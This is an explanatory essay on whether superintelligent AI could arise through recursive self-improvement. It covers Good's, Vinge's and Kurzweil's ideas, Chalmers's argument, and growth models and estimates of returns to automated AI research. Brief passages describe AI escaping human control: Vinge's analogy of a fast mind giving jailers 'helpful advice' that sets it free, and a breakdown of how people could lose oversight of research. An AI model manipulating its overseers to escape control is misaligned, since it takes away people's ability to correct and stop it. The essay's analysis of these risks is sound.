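# Could superintelligent AI turn technological progress against human interests, and is the growth of intelligence misunderstood?

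## What exactly is being claimed?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all the cognitive tasks that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that beats every living player at chess does not qualify, and neither would one that proved theorems better than every mathematician but could not plan a school timetable.

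People have argued since the 1950s about whether such a system could arrive suddenly. The route they usually describe is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion happens when this process accelerates AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. AI tools that make their own developers a little more productive each year are already a modest case of it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies explosions by how much of the supply chain is involved. A "software" explosion needs only better AI software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to speed up chip manufacture as well, which means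 waiting for factories to be built.

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change outruns human control or prediction. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually "because it's shot off toward infinity" (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). A few forecasts describe a singularity in this strict sense, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. Most people use the word more loosely, and in different ways.

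### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out a particular mechanism. The argument takes up one paragraph of the original, and runs like this:

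1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better at design than people. The claim that it could improve on itself also assumes that people designed the first such machine and did not merely stumble on it. If they designed it, a better designer should be able to design a better one.

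The explosion doesn't follow so easily. Suppose the first machine's successor scores 10 points higher on some scale of intelligence, the next one 5 points higher again, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, just as Good required, and yet the whole series never gains more than 20 points. To get an explosion, the gains have to stay large enough and come quickly enough, and the argument contains no premise about either. (The growth equations that try to fill this gap come in the next section.)

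Good also thought that ultraintelligent machines would be a short step beyond human-level ones. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good guessed in reply that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

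The paragraph is famous for calling the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote it often leave out the condition that follows, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Good therefore didn't assume that people would control the machine, but he thought the risk was necessary, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

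In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) already used the word "explosion" and said it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problems people gave them. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good, who originated the idea, therefore treated how fast machines improve and what they do with their abilities as separate matters from the start.

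### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

Good never used the word "singularity". According to a colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later tied the word to minds greater than human ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

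Vinge named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might come about. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. If it never appeared, he expected that hardware progress would level off early in the 21st century because nobody could automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and that engineers would end up with very powerful machines that never "woke up".

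Vinge mainly added that the singularity would be a point where "our models must be discarded", because the minds driving events would be beyond the understanding of the people trying to forecast them. He distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one ("weak superhumanity") from one that is better in kind ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived at high speed, would produce any human insight. He thought control looked hopeless even in the weak case. If you were locked in a house and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set you free.

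The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known popular form in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He began with a historical trend rather than a new kind of mind, as Vinge had. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so technology improves exponentially. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the pace of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, the twenty after that would take seven, and the whole twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

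Kurzweil put the singularity at around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation as a projection of how much computing power money will buy, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it takes to disrupt society. The date's precision comes from the hardware trend, but the date also depends heavily on the guess.

Two features of this version are often overlooked. Kurzweil conceded that growth rates would "still be finite", however steep they looked, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. He also expected people to merge with their technology rather than fall behind it, and wrote, "We will gain power over our fates." Vinge used the same word for a future in which people lose control.

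### Why the meanings conflict

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, "Accelerating Change", is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which forecasters can read fairly exact dates. The core claim of Vinge's school, the "Event Horizon", is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you can't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does. The core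 claim of the "Intelligence Explosion" school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

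The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the future beyond that point is unpredictable, the forecast is worthless. If there is an intelligence explosion, the forecast greatly underestimates the pace of change, because human engineers set the pace of the old trend. The unpredictability and explosion claims are also hard to reconcile, since anyone who foresees a rapid climb to superintelligence is predicting a good deal about what smarter minds will do. Yudkowsky complained that people mash all these claims together into "Singularity paste".

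They still do. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and also that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. That is close to Kurzweil's meaning, but a listener who had Vinge's in mind would hear a much more alarming claim.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Philosophers who wanted to test these ideas needed to find what the different versions had in common. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues put fifteen sets of questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists and others, including what, if anything, is accelerating and how anyone could refute the hypothesis. They found two notions in every account of a technological singularity: acceleration, meaning the growth of some quantity, and a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad follows them in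 *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), but divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Writers differ widely on which quantity they mean. Eden and colleagues list computations per second for a fixed sum of money, the total output of goods and services, and a measure of energy flow. The American writer Henry Adams proposed coal consumption early in the twentieth century, and calculated that history would reach its singularity by about 2025. Even an accurate curve of coal consumption or computing power leaves open whether anything is getting smarter. Thorstad targets the version closest to Good's, which concerns the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents.

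"Accelerating" is also ambiguous, because a growth rate can be absolute (units gained per year) or relative (percentage gained per year). Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, since the percentage stays the same. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

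The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel say the break must take machines to at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. On either standard, fast growth has to last until machines get that far, and whether it could is the part of the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks hardest.

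### Four claims in one story

The worry about superintelligence turning technology against people adds more to this hypothesis. Taken apart, it contains four claims:

1. AI progress accelerates, because AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. That progress yields systems that are superhuman across the board, and not just in a few fields.
3. People lose oversight of research: they can no longer see what the AI systems are doing, judge it, and stop or correct it.
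4. Technology then develops against human interests, in the sense that which technologies appear, or in what order, departs from what people would choose if they were informed and in control.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A company's AI systems might take over its AI research and double the pace of its progress, yet improve only at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and be hopeless at running a hospital. If they did become better than people at everything, the staff might still review each proposed experiment, understand enough to refuse some, and keep a working off switch. If the staff lost that control too, because results arrived faster than anyone could follow, the systems might still go on developing the vaccines and batteries that the staff would have asked for.

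Technological progress could also turn against human interests without accelerating. People could lose track of research done by ordinary AI systems if there were enough of it, and people have already used technology against each other without AI's help. A finding that AI has doubled the speed of research at a laboratory is therefore evidence of acceleration, but very weak evidence about who will be in charge afterwards.

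The claim about acceleration also needs something measurable that grows. According to Thorstad, earlier critics often questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent idea or denied that machines would soon reach the human level. He grants for the sake of argument that the idea is coherent and that machines may approach the human level, and he attacks the assumptions about growth instead. But he still thinks it fair to ask what "intelligence" means in the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years.

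## How could AI that does AI research speed up its own improvement?

Good's argument had no premise about how large each improvement in machine intelligence would be or how long it would take. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) looked for the missing premise by spelling out every assumption in the argument. Economists and others have since expressed the idea as an equation whose terms people can try to estimate from the history of AI.

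### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, by his comparison with the mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
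4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately excludes a lack of capacity from this definition, so the argument fails if smarter machines turn out to be unable to build still smarter ones.

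Chalmers offers two arguments that human-level AI is achievable. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

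The step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI (AI+) depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same limitation, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Programming, machine learning and simulated evolution look more promising, because engineers nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works. Chalmers thinks at least one extendible method will lead to AI, or that a simulated brain would help people find one.

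The step to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If each gain is instead half the size of the last, intelligence levels off, as it could in Good's argument. The explosion therefore depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: if one machine is more intelligent than another by some percentage, it is also better at designing intelligent machines by at least a similar percentage. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

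Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small next to the gap in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". This is suggestive but weak evidence, because it compares two people at one moment, while the thesis needs a steady relation over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers also admits that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Rescaling, for instance by taking logarithms, can turn equal percentage gains into shrinking ones. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match people's intuitive sense of "far more intelligent".

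Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It requires a capacity G such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G increases enough. G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning, in which case an explosion in programming skill would also produce one in scientific reasoning. This version doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but whether H rises with G is a separate question for each H. Chalmers finds it easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

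Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could continue the sequence but choose not to. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they mostly thought the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### The loop through the research workforce

Chalmers left open what the self-amplifying capacity would be. In most recent work it is the capacity to do AI research and development (R&D), and the amplification comes from the size of the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The fullest recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton,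 Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at AI research add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Other technologies have similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the research it does itself. An improvement in AI speeds up only a small part of the process while people still do most of the research, but it speeds up nearly all of the work on the next improvement once AI does nearly all of the research.

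The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also counts a day's worth of tokens as a day of expert work, which is correct only if the system is as good as an expert.

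If AI research were fully automated, this workforce would grow whenever software became more efficient, because the same computers could run more copies of the AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that if efficiency kept improving at its present pace, the workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

More AI researchers would not by themselves guarantee an intelligence explosion. A hundred times as many researchers may make no faster progress if ideas become a hundred times harder to find, and scarce computing power or slow training runs could also hold them up. Working out which effect is stronger requires a mathematical model of the feedback loop.

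### From Jones's equation to an explosion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.

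Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially only because the number of researchers keeps growing too.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how little it takes to turn this rather gloomy model into an explosive one. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing power, and let AI do all the research. The number of AI researchers is then the computing power available, C, times the efficiency with which the software uses it:

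L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

New chips and data centres take years to arrive, so suppose C stays the same. Then δ C^λ is a constant, which we can call k, and the exponent is another constant, p = 1 + λ − β. The whole loop comes down to

dA/dt = kA^p

The exponent p depends on two effects of rising efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If the two are equal, p is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. If β is larger, p is below 1 and the growth rate falls, although efficiency continues to rise.

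Some numbers make the difference clearer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the growth in the training efficiency of language models at about 1.1 per year. This is a continuous rate, and it means that efficiency roughly triples each year. Suppose AI takes over all the research at a moment when efficiency is growing at that rate. Solving the equation gives the growth rate t years later:

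growth rate = 1.1 / (1 − 1.1 × (p − 1) × t)

With p = 1.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1 − 0.55t. After about 1.6 years it has shrunk to a tenth, so progress is ten times as fast as at the start and efficiency is a hundred times its starting level. At about 1.8 years the bottom reaches zero and the curve becomes vertical. With p = 0.7, the bottom is 1 + 0.33t, which grows, so progress slows. After about three years, the pace has halved and efficiency is ten times its starting level. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

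| Exponent p | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 33 | no value (vertical at 1.8 years) |

In the first year the three cases are close together, and someone with noisy measurements might well be unable to tell them apart. By the end of the third year, one of them has grown too large to fit on the graph.

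### What the history of AI software suggests

Researchers usually estimate r, the returns to research effort, rather than p. The value of r is λ divided by β. If efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, just as it does when p is above 1.

The two numbers are easy to confuse, and Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p. Because p − 1 equals β × (r − 1), they are equal only at the threshold, where both are 1, or when β happens to be 1. Suppose r is 1.5. If β is 1, then p is also 1.5, and the curve in the example above goes vertical after 1.8 years. If β is 0.2, then p is only 1.1, and the same curve does so after about nine years. So r is enough to work out whether progress accelerates, but working out how quickly also requires β.

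Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, using the OpenAlex database, and measured results using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

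The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and none of the ranges include error in the method itself. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this error could be large. Papers on language models are a poor measure of the work behind those models, which borrowed one of their standard components from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate in efficiency for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume that efficiency grew steadily.

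They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at 0.85 per year and spending on compute at 1.3. With compute weighted at two-thirds of the total, research inputs grew at about 1.15 per year, slightly faster than the 1.1 for efficiency, which puts r a little below 1. This measure has the opposite fault of leaving out academic research, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, and including it would push r up again. The computing power that experiments need calls for a larger correction. If it can't grow with the number of AI researchers, one simple adjustment cuts every estimate of r to a third and leaves them all below 1.

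Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress would be. Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because β is close to 1, p and r are almost equal, at about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their figure for the recent pace of software progress, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. A year's progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks.

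The projection is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency grows at Ho and Whitfill's 1.1 per year, the first doubling takes seven and a half months and the tenfold point comes at about 29 months. The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2.6, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as more are added. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic, and hope that r is more reliable than the two numbers it is calculated from. If λ is really 1 and r is the same, the 17 months become about 23. None of these changes turns the acceleration into a slowdown, but a value of r below 1 would, and the data can't rule that out.

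The timeline also starts only when AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out a condition for progress to sustain its own acceleration before that point. On their rough calibration, each one-point rise in a widely used index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared and is rising.

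### Does the curve ever go vertical?

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is at most exponential when the exponent p is 1 or less. If p is even slightly higher, such as 1.001, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a definite date at which it would become infinitely high. Ord found that this sharp divide comes from writing the equation with a power of A, not from self-improving AI itself.

Suppose the speed of improvement is any function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

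t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve goes vertical at t* if and only if the sum is finite and improvement doesn't stop before then. For the example with p = 1.5, the sum is again 1.8 years.

If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the doubling times add up to infinity, so the curve has no vertical asymptote. A grows as a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t, and its growth rate rises exponentially but is finite at every date. Ord suggests this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues there are to learn from. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

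As Ord says, this would be little more than a curiosity if improvement were continuous. In all these equations, a gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. But real AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to work, and only then does it help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

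If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot have a vertical asymptote, whatever the function f, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If researchers in the p = 1.5 example can use the gains only every six months, efficiency after 18 months is about 5 times its starting level, compared with 33 times in the continuous version. The continuous curve goes vertical at 1.8 years, but with six-month rounds efficiency stays finite, reaching 125 times its starting level after three years and nearly 16,000 times after four. This is still much faster than exponential growth.

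The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite. The size of each gain matters much less, since adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough. Ord illustrates an asymptote with a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AI designs the computers it runs on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

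Ord doubts that real generation times can get anywhere near zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good, and such a loop probably runs out of improvements if nobody changes the model underneath. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades. If each round improves A by a constant percentage, he expects growth to be exponential while people do the research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as improvements run out.

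As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects infinity anyway. His results matter more for how people interpret the evidence. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that wouldn't show that it was heading for a vertical asymptote, though many people would assume so. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of f, so measurements over a limited period can't settle it. Likewise, an estimate of r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it proves one only if Jones's equation holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. The lack of an asymptote wouldn't make the process safe, either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

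### More workers or smarter ones?

In these calculations, A stands for efficiency, so the standard equation describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". The same hardware runs more and more AI researchers, but the equation doesn't include any increase in how intelligent each one is. Ord thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making better minds whenever that would help more. However, he thinks we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

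The gap matters because more workers can't always replace better ones. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues try to account for smarter systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction. One brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case intelligence matters more than the equation implies. But intelligence may also have been growing much more slowly than efficiency.

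*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's efficiency at research from its capability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the alternative model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power is spread over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

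Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold for both. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

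Capability in this sense means only capability at AI research. Ord notes that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that excels at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could accelerate and satisfy every condition on r and p while broad abilities improved no faster than before.

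## What could keep the acceleration from lasting?

The growth equations in the previous section hold their exponents fixed, so an explosion that begins in them never ends, which nobody expects in reality. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, accept that r, the returns to research effort, must eventually fall below 1 because AI will run into computational and physical limits. People disagree about how soon that will happen and how much will change first.

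Some obstacles would stop the acceleration, so that progress settled at a steady pace or faded. Others would only delay the acceleration or make it gentler, so progress would still keep speeding up. People who point to an obstacle often don't say which kind they mean.

### Extending the curve

The simplest argument that acceleration will last is that it has lasted so far. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that earlier generations were wrong to expect a future much like their present. He even saw "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

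Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, starts from a law that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. The population X grows in proportion to the number of rabbits there already are, and also to the room left below some ceiling M:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops, which gives the curve an S shape. Modis calculates that the S-curve and the matching exponential differ by 15 per cent, enough for most people to notice, once growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, when only a sevenfold increase is left. He concludes from American oil production, chip-making and world population that a trend has at most about fourteenfold growth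 left when it starts to affect society seriously, which he thinks is too little to be alarming.

Kurzweil admits that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, but expects this to happen only after the singularity. He also argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so small S-curves follow each other indefinitely. Modis answers that the whole series lies inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too.

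Modis may well be right about the shape, but he set at least one ceiling too low. The number of transistors on Intel's processors had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, or about 20 times by 2012, and he allowed for at most three more doublings. Thorstad reports that the best chips, not only Intel's, went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings. The best chips of 2022 therefore had about four times as many transistors as Modis's ceiling allowed.

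Extrapolation has also overestimated growth. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, projected it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

In a later paper, Modis checked the forecast he had made in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that change in general was about to slow down. An exponential trend would have produced three "cosmic" milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. It's hard to give this much weight, since somebody has to decide what counts as a cosmic milestone.

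Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's extrapolation in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast computers, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate one, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045 because of a "complexity brake," meaning that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

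AI Impacts objects that the argument includes no measurements. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, AI could still arrive by a particular date, and we would need comparable figures for the speed and the distance to tell whether it will. Engineers have since got much further than Allen expected by creating AI from scratch, and they built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain. But the idea that each advance makes the next one harder isn't limited to brain research, and economists have measured the effect in other fields.

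### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared industries' research effort with the growth it produced. In their best-known example, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

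Thorstad adds figures from other researchers. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on farm research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the slow fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer.

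AI researchers would face this difficulty too, because its main cause is the shrinking supply of good ideas left to find, and better researchers would still be drawing on that same supply. Thorstad grants that machines would have one advantage, because part of the difficulty comes from how much a researcher has to know already, and machines are good at holding large stocks of knowledge.

But the growth equation already allows for falling research productivity through its exponent β, and an explosion requires only that a growing workforce more than makes up for it. In the chip industry, research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do their own research, with the workforce doubling whenever the transistor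 count did, the industry would have accelerated despite its falling productivity.

An r of 5 is too high for AI software. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software explosion increases only the labour, so its returns are lower. The AI estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when companies train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. Some of the past decade's software progress may therefore have depended on a growing supply of computing power.

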